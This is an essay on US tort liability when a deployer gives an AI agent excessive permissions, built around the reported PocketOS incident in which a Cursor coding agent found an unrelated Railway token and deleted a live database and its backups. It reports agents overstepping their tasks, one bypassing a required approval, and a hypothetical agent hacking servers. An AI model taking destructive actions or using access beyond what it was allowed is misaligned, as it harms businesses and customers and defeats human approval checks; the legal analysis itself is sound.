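# Who bears fault when a deployer gives an AI agent excessive permissions

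## The parties behind an agent's permissions, and the PocketOS deletion

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and carries out steps itself, using tools such as a command line or a payment service. An agent can do little without access to files, accounts and business systems, but people often give it more access than a task needs or leave passwords where it can find them. This extra access is usually called excessive permissions. If the agent does damage with it, the injured person may seek compensation from the company that trained the model, the companies whose tools the agent used, or whoever put the agent to work. In the United States, such claims mostly fall under state tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm. No court is known to have divided the blame for such an incident.

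On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Railway, a cloud host, stored the database. Farrant (2026) reported in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the deletion as incident 1469.

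### How the deletion happened

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, so it looked for an API token, a kind of password that lets one program give commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. It used the token to send Railway a single request to delete a volume, or storage disk, which held the live database and, by Crane's account, the backups. Both were gone nine seconds later, and the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

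Crane then asked the agent why it had done this and published the reply as a confession. The reply listed the rules the agent had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next in the conversation, and this conversation already included the deletion and Crane's question. *LLM Safety and Controls*, a page of Cursor's documentation, explains that models generate text from probability distributions and do not look up facts. The reply is therefore no evidence of why the agent acted, although the request that reached Railway is good evidence of what it did.

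The reply quotes a rule against destructive commands, but the rule as quoted concerns git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and does not mention databases. Crane wrote that the rule is consistent with Cursor's published instructions to the model and with PocketOS's own project rules. A court could check that against the files themselves, without relying on the model's quotation.

### What each party decided

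PocketOS was the deployer, the business that puts an agent to use and decides what it can access. The user, who gives the agent its task, is often the deployer or one of its employees. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for PocketOS's services. Somebody left the token in a file on a machine where the agent ran.

A token's scope is the set of actions and systems it unlocks. Security engineers follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. Railway now gives AI agents the same advice in its sign-in instructions: "Choose the narrowest token that does the job." The job in this case was to change web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the account.

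Railway was the service vendor, the company that issues the tokens and whose system the agent acts on. It had decided what kinds of token to offer, how to present them, and what happened when a deletion request arrived. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, in a copy from ten days before the incident, stated that the deletion command would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". The caveats at the foot of its *Backups* page included "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." A customer who found both sentences had fair warning, but someone who only wanted to change a web address had little reason to look for either.

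Railway had warning too. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer used the same command to remove one of two conflicting volumes, picked the wrong one, and then asked for help on Railway's support forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard, Railway's management website. The report doesn't mention an AI agent. Still, when Crane posted about the PocketOS deletion on X, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that such a thing "1000% shouldn't be possible", although one of his employees had recently explained to a customer that it was. In an earlier thread, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny had worried that wiping a production volume by mistake would delete its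 backups as well.

Cursor was the agent-software vendor, the company that sells the program in which the model runs and acts. Cursor and Railway are both tool vendors, since each supplied something the agent used. Cursor's main safeguard was the approval prompt, a request that a person confirm an action before the agent takes it. Under the 2025 version of Cursor's *Agent Security*, terminal commands needed approval by default, but reading files did not. So the agent could open the file containing the token without asking, but the user should have seen the deletion command before it ran. Users could switch the prompts off, though. In a later version of *Agent Security*, Cursor tells users never to use "Run Everything", the mode that skips all the checks.

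Crane doesn't say in his post whether a prompt appeared that Friday or whether PocketOS had turned prompts off, though few facts matter more to the dispute. Much of the blame moves to PocketOS if someone there clicked "approve" or had chosen to let commands run without prompts, and to Cursor if the prompts were on and the command ran anyway. Crane cites a Cursor team member's December 2025 admission of a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user agrees. He does not claim that this bug caused PocketOS's loss.

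Even a working permission prompt protects less than it seems to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

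Cursor's other protections were weaker than a customer might suppose. Cursor recommends an ignore file in *Agent Security* to block the agent from chosen files, but warns in *LLM Safety and Controls* that this file is not a security boundary. It also says there that written rules for the model are "suggestions, not guarantees", and that an agent on the user's own machine can do whatever the user's account can do. On Cursor's forum, a reply to *Critical incident*, a customer's report of a deleted documents folder, says that the protection for files outside a project covers editing tools but not terminal commands. Crane contrasts these limits with the company's public claims about "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying production systems. How far a vendor must live up to such claims depends on product liability and contract law.

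The remaining supplier was Anthropic, the developer of the underlying AI model. It was not involved with the token or the database; its decisions concerned how the model behaves and whether to release it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic recorded a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour but some increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer. The increase was not enough to change its deployment assessment. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* describes a similar finding from another Anthropic report, that the model at times took risky actions in coding work without asking permission. Neither finding is about databases, but both make it harder to argue that nobody could have expected a coding agent to overstep its task.

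### Crane's account and Railway's

Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote his post. A few days later, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway's company blog. Each man's company might be held responsible for the event he described.

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token scope | Every token is "effectively root": no limits by action, environment or resource | Narrower tokens existed, down to one environment in one project |
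| Warning | None when he created the token | The flow "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" |
| Deletion | One request, with no confirmation and no check for live data | The API obeyed a valid token, as it would for any script; the dashboard had a 48-hour delay and this endpoint did not |
| Backups | In the same volume, and lost with it | Separate off-site "disaster backups" existed; the deletion made backups look unavailable |

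The documents show that each side is partly right about token scope. Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a copy older than the incident, lists a project token that works in a single environment. About two years earlier, pascal had asked in *API key with restricted scope?* whether a key for a single project would work with the API, and learned that it would. So Crane was wrong to write that nobody could limit a token by environment, but right that tokens could not be limited by action. The current table in Railway's *Public API* lists token types that differ in where they work. Only OAuth, a login method for outside apps, has permissions that a user grants individually.

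This weakens both accounts. PocketOS wanted to manage web addresses, presumably those of its live service. The narrowest token for that purpose would have covered the production environment, which held the database. Nothing in Railway's table suggests that such a token could change a domain but not delete a disk. A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent, but it couldn't have managed live addresses. A more careful customer, choosing among the tokens Railway offered, might still have lost the database.

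The two men hardly disagree about the warning. Abdelwahab conceded that a customer who took the easiest route through the menu ended up with a broader token than the job required. This is partly because selecting "No workspace" creates the broadest token, which works for every workspace in the account, according to Railway's current documentation. Other customers had misunderstood the token types before, though some jobs did need the broad one. In jjao's *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a customer learned from Railway that the job required an account-wide token, and admitted not having known that workspace tokens were separate.

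There is no account from Cursor or Anthropic, the two companies that could best explain how the command got from the model to the terminal. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, asked both for comment and printed none from either. Mark Tyson, writing in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), had seen no statement from them either.

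### The recovery, and what Railway changed

PocketOS recovered its data, which by Leib's account Crane announced on the Sunday. Both Crane and Cooper said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Until then, PocketOS had been running on the three-month-old backup. On the Saturday, renters had arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent that day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

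Abdelwahab announced that all deletions through the API would now be delayed by 48 hours, during which they could be undone, and that deletion of backups would also be delayed. Railway would also review how it presents token scopes. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway employee confirmed the grace period for volumes in a reply to sungkhum. Another employee, replying to document8n in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, said that Railway was separating backups from volumes and advised customers to keep an off-site copy of anything important.

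Railway's fix seems to be narrower than announced. In June, a customer accidentally deleted a whole project from the command line, and Railway's support staff told them that deletions by command line or API were still immediate and permanent (whoszsubham, 2026, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*). In August, Railway's support bot told another customer that volumes containing data wait 48 hours before removal (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026). Most likely, the delay covers requests to delete a volume but did not, at least in June, cover the deletion of a project containing one. Railway also still warns customers in its Postgres guide that its backups do not protect against deleting the volume itself.

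A claimant could make only limited use of these repairs in a lawsuit. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars using a later repair to prove that the defendant was negligent or its product defective, and most states have a similar rule. The aim is to avoid punishing people for fixing things. A claimant may still bring up the repair if the defendant argues that a safer design was impossible, but Railway could hardly argue that, since its dashboard already had the delay.

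### Granted access, reachable access, and whose loss it is

Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted a fully permission API token". The word "granted" is questionable because, as far as either account shows, nobody at PocketOS gave the agent the domain token; it was just somewhere the agent could reach. A deployer grants access on purpose when it pastes a key into the agent's settings, or when it connects the agent to a service and selects the projects the agent may use. Railway offers the second kind of connection through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools. The user logs in through a browser and picks the projects, which leaves no token on the disk. PocketOS's agent did not use this connection.

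A person who grants an agent access has thought about the agent and the access together, or at least had the chance to, while someone who leaves a token in a file may have thought about neither. A court need not excuse the second person, even if leaving the token there seems more innocent. What the deployer knew matters most. Crane says he did not know the token's scope and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if anyone there had known. He does not say he was unaware that the token was in the file or that Cursor could read the file.

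It also matters who suffered the loss. PocketOS was both the deployer and a victim. If it sued Railway or Cursor, the defendants would point to its own handling of the token, and in most states a jury would then reduce PocketOS's recovery by its share of the fault. PocketOS also might not be able to recover its own losses in tort and might have to rely on its contracts instead.

The rental companies were third-party victims, meaning that they were harmed but neither deployed the agent nor supplied any part of it. They had not chosen Cursor, stored a token or picked a host, and Crane wrote that they "had no idea any of it was possible". They did nothing careless that would reduce an award. If they sued, PocketOS would be one of the defendants, and the court would have to decide how to divide the loss between PocketOS and its suppliers. A renter left without a car is one step further removed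 and has a contract with the rental company, but probably with nobody else in the chain.

### What an injured party has to prove

Most such claims would be for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. American courts commonly break it into five elements: duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damage. To win, the claimant has to show that each is more likely true than not.

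Duty is an obligation to take care towards the person harmed. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of bodily injury or property damage generally owes this duty. Courts are much more reluctant to find a duty when the only loss is money, which is a serious obstacle for a rental company that lost a Saturday's business.

A defendant breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. A claimant could argue that PocketOS breached it by leaving a token with unknown permissions where an agent could read it, and that Railway breached it by carrying out the deletion immediately or by having a confusing menu. A bad outcome does not establish breach, because reasonable people also have accidents. The claimant has to name the precaution that the defendant should have taken.

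A claimant usually proves factual cause by showing that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. More than one act can meet this test. If PocketOS had not stored the token in the file, the agent could not have used it. If Railway's endpoint had waited 48 hours, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion. Neither company can therefore clear itself by blaming the other. The token's breadth may not meet the test. If a token limited to the production environment would also have allowed the deletion, then choosing an account-wide token did not cause it, even if the choice was careless.

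Under the doctrine of proximate cause, a defendant is liable only for the general kind of harm that made its conduct careless. Leaving a powerful token in an open file is dangerous because someone or something may use it to destroy data, which is what happened here. The defendants' best reply is that they could not have foreseen that an agent would search for a token nobody had mentioned and use it for something nobody had asked for. That reply would have been stronger in 2023. By April 2026, Anthropic had noted overreach in its own tests, and Crane could list several earlier cases of Cursor's agent destroying users' files. Railway had advertised its agent connection the day before the deletion. All of them had some reason to expect agents to use the access they found in unintended ways, although how much each knew would have to be proved.

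Damage means actual loss, so a near miss supports no claim for compensation. The recovery cut PocketOS's losses from three months of records to an outage and days of repair work. If Railway had found no usable copy, the same conduct would have led to a far larger claim.

Under strict product liability, the claimant must prove that the seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the seller was careless. American courts recognise defects in manufacture, in design, and in instructions or warnings. Strict liability differs most from negligence for manufacturing defects, where one item comes out wrong despite every care. The difference is smaller for design and warnings, because in many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design or a better warning would have reduced the danger, which is close to arguing that the seller was careless.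 Strict liability also applies only to businesses that sell or supply the product. It might apply to Cursor, Anthropic or Railway if a court treats their software as a product and Railway's token menu or endpoint as a defect. PocketOS deployed a tool that others made, so claims against it would be for negligence or breach of contract.

Nobody can bring any of these claims against the agent, because a defendant has to be a legal person. That means a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that the law allows to sue, own property and owe debts. Neither American state law nor European Union law gives an AI system that status. Claude Opus 4.6 has no assets or insurance to pay a judgment, and nobody can serve it with a lawsuit. Cooper's "rogue customer AI" and Crane's description of a confessing agent do not identify anyone who can pay. A jury that divides the fault for the PocketOS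 deletion cannot assign 40% of it to the model and leave that share unpaid. The agent's conduct still matters to causation, and a court may attribute it to one of the people or companies behind the agent.

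## When granting broad permissions is negligent

A deployer breaches its duty of care if a reasonable person in its place would have given the agent less access or supervised it more closely. According to *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), the main question is whether the deployer could reasonably rely on that particular agent for the job. Using AI does not in itself raise the standard of care. A company that reasonably lets a coding agent work unattended can still be careless in leaving passwords on the same machine.

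### Comparing the precaution with the risk

American courts often explain reasonable care as a comparison of costs. The best-known version comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a federal appeal from 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the employee in charge of it was ashore. The barge's owner wanted compensation, and the court had to decide whether the owner should bear part of the loss for leaving the barge unattended. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Under this test, which lawyers call the Hand formula, it is negligent to skip a precaution when

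B < P × L

If PocketOS sued Railway or Cursor, it would be in much the same position as the barge owner, because the court would have to examine how careful PocketOS itself had been.

Suppose a business has given an agent a token that can delete its live database, and a deletion would cost $250,000. Narrowing the token would take $100 of an engineer's time and cut the yearly chance of a deletion from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. P is the risk that the precaution removes, which is 2 in 1,000. P × L is $500, five times the cost of narrowing the token, so leaving it broad is negligent. The table below applies the same test to other precautions. All of these numbers are invented.

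| Precaution | Cost (B) | Effect | Expected loss avoided (P × L) | Negligent to skip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the token | $100 | Chance of deletion falls by 1 in 500 | $500 | Yes |
| Keep an off-site backup | $300 | Cost of a deletion falls from $250,000 to $25,000 | $675 | Yes |
| Narrow the token when there is already an off-site backup | $100 | Chance of a $25,000 loss falls by 1 in 500 | $50 | No |
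| Pay an engineer to watch the agent all year | $100,000 | Chance of deletion falls from 3 in 1,000 to zero | $750 | No |

As the third row shows, a deployer with a good backup has less reason to limit its tokens' permissions to guard against data loss. A backup doesn't help if the agent publishes customer records or sends money to the wrong account.

Under the formula, the token's breadth is a weak basis for finding PocketOS negligent, because even the narrowest token for the job would probably have reached the database. Taking the token out of the file or keeping a recent copy of the data elsewhere would have taken little effort and prevented most of the loss. A claimant would do better to accuse PocketOS of skipping one of those precautions.

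The formula also limits what the law can require of a deployer, since nobody has to take a precaution that costs more than it saves. Herbosch regards this limit as a weackness. He proposes changing the law to judge deployers more strictly the better they understood the agent's flaws, with something close to strict liability for those who were well informed. He also sees a good argument for relaxing the standard slightly for people who supervise routine work, because nobody can stay alert through hundreds of harmless warnings.

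This excuse is much weaker for permissions. A deployer typically sets up a token once, with time to think, and its limits then apply to every command the agent sends. A business that knows its staff will approve almost anything by the end of the day has more reason to restrict what they can approve.

### Evidence of the risk

In a real case, nobody will know P. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch concedes that the Hand test struggles with systems as unpredictable and opaque as AI agents. But a jury doesn't need an exact figure. In the example above, narrowing the token is worthwhile if it removes a risk of more than 1 in 2,500, so the jury only has to decide whether the risk is greater than that.

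Laboratory tests provide limited evidence of the risk. *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which attackers tried to divert agents from their tasks. New attack techniques succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the baseline attacks. In a test with repeated attempts, the success rate rose from 57% to 80% when attackers had 25 tries. These figures measure how often attacks succeed, but not how often they occur or how often an agent does something destructive without an attacker, as happened at PocketOS.

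Courts therefore rely on other evidence, such as custom, meaning what others in the same business usually do, but custom is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that working radios would have warned them about. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but the court, again in an opinion by Hand, still held the tugs' owner liable. A deployer could likewise be held liable even if it proved that most businesses leave broad tokens in their project files.

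Industry advice is easier to find than evidence of industry practice. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* tells app makers to strictly limit a model's tools and permissions and to require human approval for high-impact operations. Railway gives customers similar advice about tokens. Such advice is good evidence that the precaution was known and feasible, but weak evidence that most deployers follow it.

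The most detailed written guidance comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces damaging actions by AI systems to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. In one example, a tool that only needs to read a database connects with an account that can also change and delete records. OWASP advises giving such a tool only the permissions it needs and enforcing that limit in the database itself.

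PocketOS could cite the same OWASP document against its suppliers. OWASP also lists it as a fault when a tool deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. It says the system receiving a request should check whether the action is allowed, rather than leave the decision to the model. Railway checked that the token was valid but did not ask anyone to confirm the deletion.

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition that drew on thousands of real incidents and moved excessive agency from sixth place to third (OWASP, 2026). Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, said expert opinion and the incident record matched most clearly on this risk. The new edition would help a claimant in a case about a later incident, but a court has to judge PocketOS by what a reasonable business would have known in April, when the 2025 edition was current.

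A count of past incidents can prove that a danger was known, but it can't establish P, the probability of harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection, in which someone's input changes a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend, would not have made OWASP's top ten LLM risks on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop it, so few successful attacks reach public databases. Incident counts also leave out how many agents ran without trouble.

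NIST's older and more general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes least privilege (AC-6), which applies to programs acting on a user's behalf as well as to users themselves. NIST plans to publish versions of its controls for AI agents in late 2026 or 2027, and has released a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorization. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). But a concept paper still open to comment is poor evidence of what a reasonable business already does. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, offers better evidence in its long-standing advice to work out the minimum access a program needs, allow that and deny the rest.

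*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises discussions that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) held with more than 20 people from the country's legal community. Their general view was that a party falls below the standard of care if its safeguards are insufficient, particularly in the area it controls. A deployer can fall below that standard by choosing an unsuitable job for the agent. The group found it hard to say how many safeguards are enough. Its discussion concerns Singapore law and would not bind an American court, though the elements of negligence are similar.

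All of this guidance is voluntary for an ordinary private company. In most states, a court may let the jury consider a voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable care, but breaking it does not prove negligence. Standards writers have no authority to make law, and they may describe ideal practice without considering what it would cost a three-person company. The jury must decide what was reasonable in the circumstances. Complying with a standard is also evidence of care, but not a complete defence.

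In many states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim. A company can make a voluntary standard binding on itself by promising in a contract to follow it.

### Whether the precaution would have helped

A claimant who proves a breach must still show that it caused the harm. This is simple when several safeguards were missing and any one of them would have saved the data, because each omission counts as a cause.

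Fault is harder to assign when fixing one mistake would have changed nothing. Suppose a deployer turned off approval prompts, but the user on duty would have clicked "approve" without reading. Turning the prompts off was careless, but the deployer can argue that the data would have been lost anyway. Anthropic's finding that users approve nearly all permission prompts would support that argument somewhat, but it is weak evidence of what a user would do if asked to approve deleting a disk.

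Courts make an exception when two causes were each enough to do the damage. In the textbook case, two fires set by different people merge and burn down a house. Both people are liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. Something similar applies if two employees leave powerful tokens in different files and the agent uses the first one it finds. The token it used caused the deletion and the other did not, even though the other would have worked just as well.

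Herbosch considers causation one of the harder problems in AI cases, since even a well-made agent sometimes makes mistakes and it may be impossible to tell whether better training would have prevented a particular one. He suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, which awards damages in proportion to the chance that proper care would have prevented the harm. If that chance was 40% and the loss was $250,000, the claimant would get $100,000 under this rule but nothing under the ordinary one, because the breach probably made no difference. Courts have mostly limited loss of chance to medical cases, and the European Union dropped a proposal that would have helped people harmed by AI by presuming causation.

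A case against a deployer over an access token may be easier to prove than a case against a model developer over the model's judgement. An engineer can test whether the token can delete a volume and get the same answer every time. IMDA's group similarly observed that experts can examine the fixed parts of an agent system, such as access controls, more easily than they can explain what a model learned in training. This difference in ease of proof doesn't mean that the deployer was more at fault.

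### What the deployer had to foresee

Negligence law does not hold people responsible for harm that no reasonable person would have expected. Some scholars think this is a serious obstacle in AI cases, because nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do. Herbosch lists Andrew Selbst, Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner among those who have raised it.

His answer is that the law requires only that the type of harm be foreseeable. If a deployer could have foreseen data loss, failing to predict the exact commands that would cause it is no excuse. IMDA's group discussed the same distinction using the example of a company that deploys a trading agent. The company might never imagine that the agent would steal from other users' accounts, but it would expect that an agent trading with real money could cause financial losses. Under Singapore law, as under English law, it is generally enough that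 the type of harm was foreseeable, although the group admitted that the type of harm can be hard to separate from the way it came about.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, is most concerned with alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues goals different from the ones people gave it. The specific failure may be impossible to predict, so liability depends on how generally a court describes the danger. Lior wants courts to describe it very generally, because AI companies know about the problem and sell their systems anyway. Otherwise, she argues, companies and users could escape liability by pointing to the unpredictability that makes AI dangerous.

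This argument is attractive, but if the foreseeable danger is only that an AI system might do something harmful, then every harm is foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement no longer limits anything. Some members of IMDA's group argued, much as Lior does, that everyone involved already knows agents behave unexpectedly. In its hard case, however, the group noted that foreseeability would probably remain a problem unless someone defined the type of harm more narrowly.

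Excessive permissions offer a sensible middle level at which to describe the foreseeable harm. A token's scope lists what can go wrong if someone misuses it. If a token can delete a database, a deployer can foresee that the database might be deleted, whether by an agent, a careless employee or a thief. Describing the harm this way excludes most other disasters and doesn't require anyone to predict how a model will behave. Crane said he did not know the token's scope, which complicates this, but a court would ask whether he should have found out.

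One part of Herbosch's argument is now weaker. He thought the category of harm was foreseeable partly because AI systems at the time did specific, limited tasks, and he accepted that this might change. IMDA's group was already discussing personal assistants with broad control over a user's device. When an agent can do almost anything on a computer, the possible harm is hard to predict from its task and much easier to predict from its permissions.

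The agent's behaviour at PocketOS was not unheard of, either. IMDA's group learned of a similar case, in which a coding agent had fixed a bug but needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent got round the approval requirement and put its fix into the live system.

### When someone else's failure relieves the deployer

A superseding cause is a later event so far removed from the danger a wrongdoer created that it can relieve the wrongdoer of liability. If the rental companies sued PocketOS, PocketOS might argue that Railway's instant deletion was a superseding cause, or that Cursor's guardrails should have stopped the command.

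Neither argument looks strong. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, a later independent act does not relieve a defendant if the harm came from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. One reason to keep powerful tokens out of an agent's reach is that a prompt, a guardrail or a recovery system may fail, so such a failure is part of the risk the deployer took. Railway's published instructions had also described the deletion as permanent, so PocketOS could not easily argue that a permanent deletion was extraordinary.

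The answer could change if Railway had promised in writing a 48-hour delay, and an angry employee had secretly switched it off and erased the backups. A court could then reasonably find that this sabotage was not among the risks of leaving a token in a file.

The same rule applies to suppliers that blame the deployer. Herbosch mentions that Tesla made a similar argument after an accident involving a partly self-driving car. He expects the defence to have little success in AI cases, since American law can hold a person liable for negligently enabling someone else's negligence. He also thinks accepting it would be bad policy, because developers would try to show that users were careless instead of making their agents safer. Other scholars have criticised liability for enabling others' negligence.

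### When everyone took care

IMDA's group tested the law on a hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y. She gives it access to a document with her contact details and a payment card that has a spending limit, and tells it to ask before doing anything sensitive. One night, the agent has to book a popular class when booking opens at midnight, but the document is stored with a cloud company whose servers are down for maintenance. The agent hacks into the servers to get it. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers have their identities stolen.

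Alice is hard to blame. She gave the agent limited access for a clear purpose, and it did the damage by breaking into a system she had never given it access to. Narrower permissions would not have stopped it. Hacking was also such an extreme step for a booking assistant that a court might find the harm unforeseeable. The group doubted that Company Y had a close enough relationship with the cloud company and the other customers to owe them a duty of care under Singapore law.

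The group accepted that everyone in the chain might have taken reasonable care and the harm still happened. Whether Company Y took reasonable care is open to doubt, because the instruction to ask first was part of Alice's prompt, and OWASP warns against relying on a model to decide whether an action is allowed. Y could perhaps have built a check outside the model that paused unusual actions until Alice woke up. Whether that check would have recognised the hack depends on how the agent carried it out, which the group did not specify.

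If everyone took reasonable care, negligence law leaves the loss with the cloud company and its customers, who chose neither the agent nor the task. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Negligence law has the same gap for other accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The gap may grow with agents as people give them more work and less supervision.

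IMDA's group considered strict liability as an alternative. The model developer, Company Y and any business deploying the agent could share liability from the start, with one of them paying the victim and then recovering money from the others. Supporters liked that victims would not have to work through the technical evidence first. Opponents feared that companies would face unlimited claims, that users would become less careful, and that the rule would treat developers who invested in safety the same as those who didn't. The group did not settle the disagreement, but it discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer cases, or capping the amount.

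## Negligent entrustment

In IMDA's example, Alice had no warning that her booking agent would break into a server. Someone who does have a warning may face a more specific claim called negligent entrustment, which applies to a person who gives a dangerous thing to someone they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. Typical cases involve lending a car to a drunk driver or a gun to a child. The claimant sues the lender for the lender's own carelessness in handing the thing over.

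### The rule and an ordinary case

*Negligent Entrustment*, a page from an online textbook, takes its definition from section 308 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an earlier edition of the American Law Institute's summary of tort law. Under section 308, a defendant is negligent in letting a third person use a "thing", or take part in an activity, that the defendant controls if the defendant knows or should know that the person is likely to create an unreasonable risk of harm to others.

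Section 390 is narrower. It covers someone who supplies a chattel (movable property) to a person likely to use it dangerously "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise". The supplier is liable only if they know this or have reason to know it, and only for physical harm. In the Restatement, a person who "should know" may have to make enquiries, while a person with "reason to know" only has to draw the obvious conclusion from facts they already have. Section 390 therefore requires less of a supplier who has seen nothing wrong than a "should know" standard would.

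A gun sale in Florida illustrates the elements of negligent entrustment. On 14 December 1987, Thomas Knapp drank a fifth of whiskey and a case of beer, by his own account, and then bought a rifle and bullets at a K-Mart. He could not write legibly enough to complete the federal firearms form, so the clerk filled in another one for him to initial and sign. Knapp then rammed a car carrying his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, and shot her, leaving her quadriplegic. In 1997, in *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corporation*, the Supreme Court of Florida held that she could sue the store for negligent entrustment.

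K-Mart had supplied the rifle, and Knapp was too drunk to be trusted with it. The clerk testified that Knapp did not seem drunk, but the clerk had watched him fail to fill in a form, so a jury could find that the clerk had reason to know Knapp was drunk. A shooting is also the kind of harm that makes it careless to sell a gun to a drunk man.

In a Michigan case, the buyer had taken ammunition from a self-service shelf. The court distinguished that case partly because K-Mart's clerk had to fetch the rifle and help with the paperwork. It also cited a Florida decision against a bystander who handed a man's gun to him during a fistfight and could foresee what he might do with it.

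### Entrusting credentials to an agent

A deployer that gives an agent a powerful token is rather like a parent handing over car keys. The deployer controls the token and may well know that agents sometimes overstep their tasks. The deployer doesn't own the cloud host's servers, but the bystander in Florida didn't own the gun either. A token is only a string of characters, so it is hardly a chattel, but a court could more easily call it a "thing" under section 308.

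The main difficulty is that the recipient is an AI agent, which is not a person in law, whereas section 308 refers to a "third person" and section 390 to "another".

Some courts require the recipient to have been negligent too. In *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011), the Supreme Court of California held that an employer can be liable for entrusting a vehicle to a bad driver only if the driver then drove negligently. An AI agent cannot be negligent in the legal sense, so this rule, applied literally, would defeat every negligent entrustment claim against its deployer.

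A court need not be so literal. Giving a gun to a child is a classic case of negligent entrustment, even though a very young child often cannot be legally negligent. The adult is at fault because the child cannot be expected to take care. The same reasoning would suit an AI agent. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that AI agents don't have intentions as humans do, so the law should use objective standards. Under such a standard, a jury could ask whether a careful engineer would have sent the deletion command, without asking what the agent meant by it. O'Keefe et al. (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, go further and treat AI agents as legal actors with their own duties, but a plaintiff can sue the deployer for ordinary negligence without that change.

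PocketOS would have two further defences. The first is that it never handed the token to the agent. This might fail, because the Florida court cited with approval a decision that a gun owner could be liable for making a gun accessible to a dangerous person. The second is that a gun's danger is obvious, whereas Crane says he didn't know what the token could do. A claimant would have to prove that PocketOS should have known about both the token's power and the agent's tendency to use whatever access it found.

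### Entrusting an agent to a customer

The vendor might instead be the party that entrusted the agent. If the rental companies sued Cursor on this theory, they would argue that it supplied a coding agent to a business unfit to run one. The business is a legal person, and the Restatement's comments, which the Florida court adopted, extend section 390 to sellers as well as lenders. Some courts are reluctant to apply the rule to sellers, who usually give up control of what they sell. That objection is weaker for subscription software, because the vendor can still suspend the account.

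The vendor usually lacks knowledge of the particular customer. Cursor's customers sign up online, so Cursor is closer to the Michigan shop with the self-service shelf than to K-Mart's gun counter. The Florida court had earlier refused to hold a car dealer liable for selling to a visibly bad driver. It based that decision on a statute, but it also doubted that it could limit such claims to sellers who happened to notice a buyer's incompetence during an ordinary sale. The judges presumably worried that every dealer would have to test its customers.

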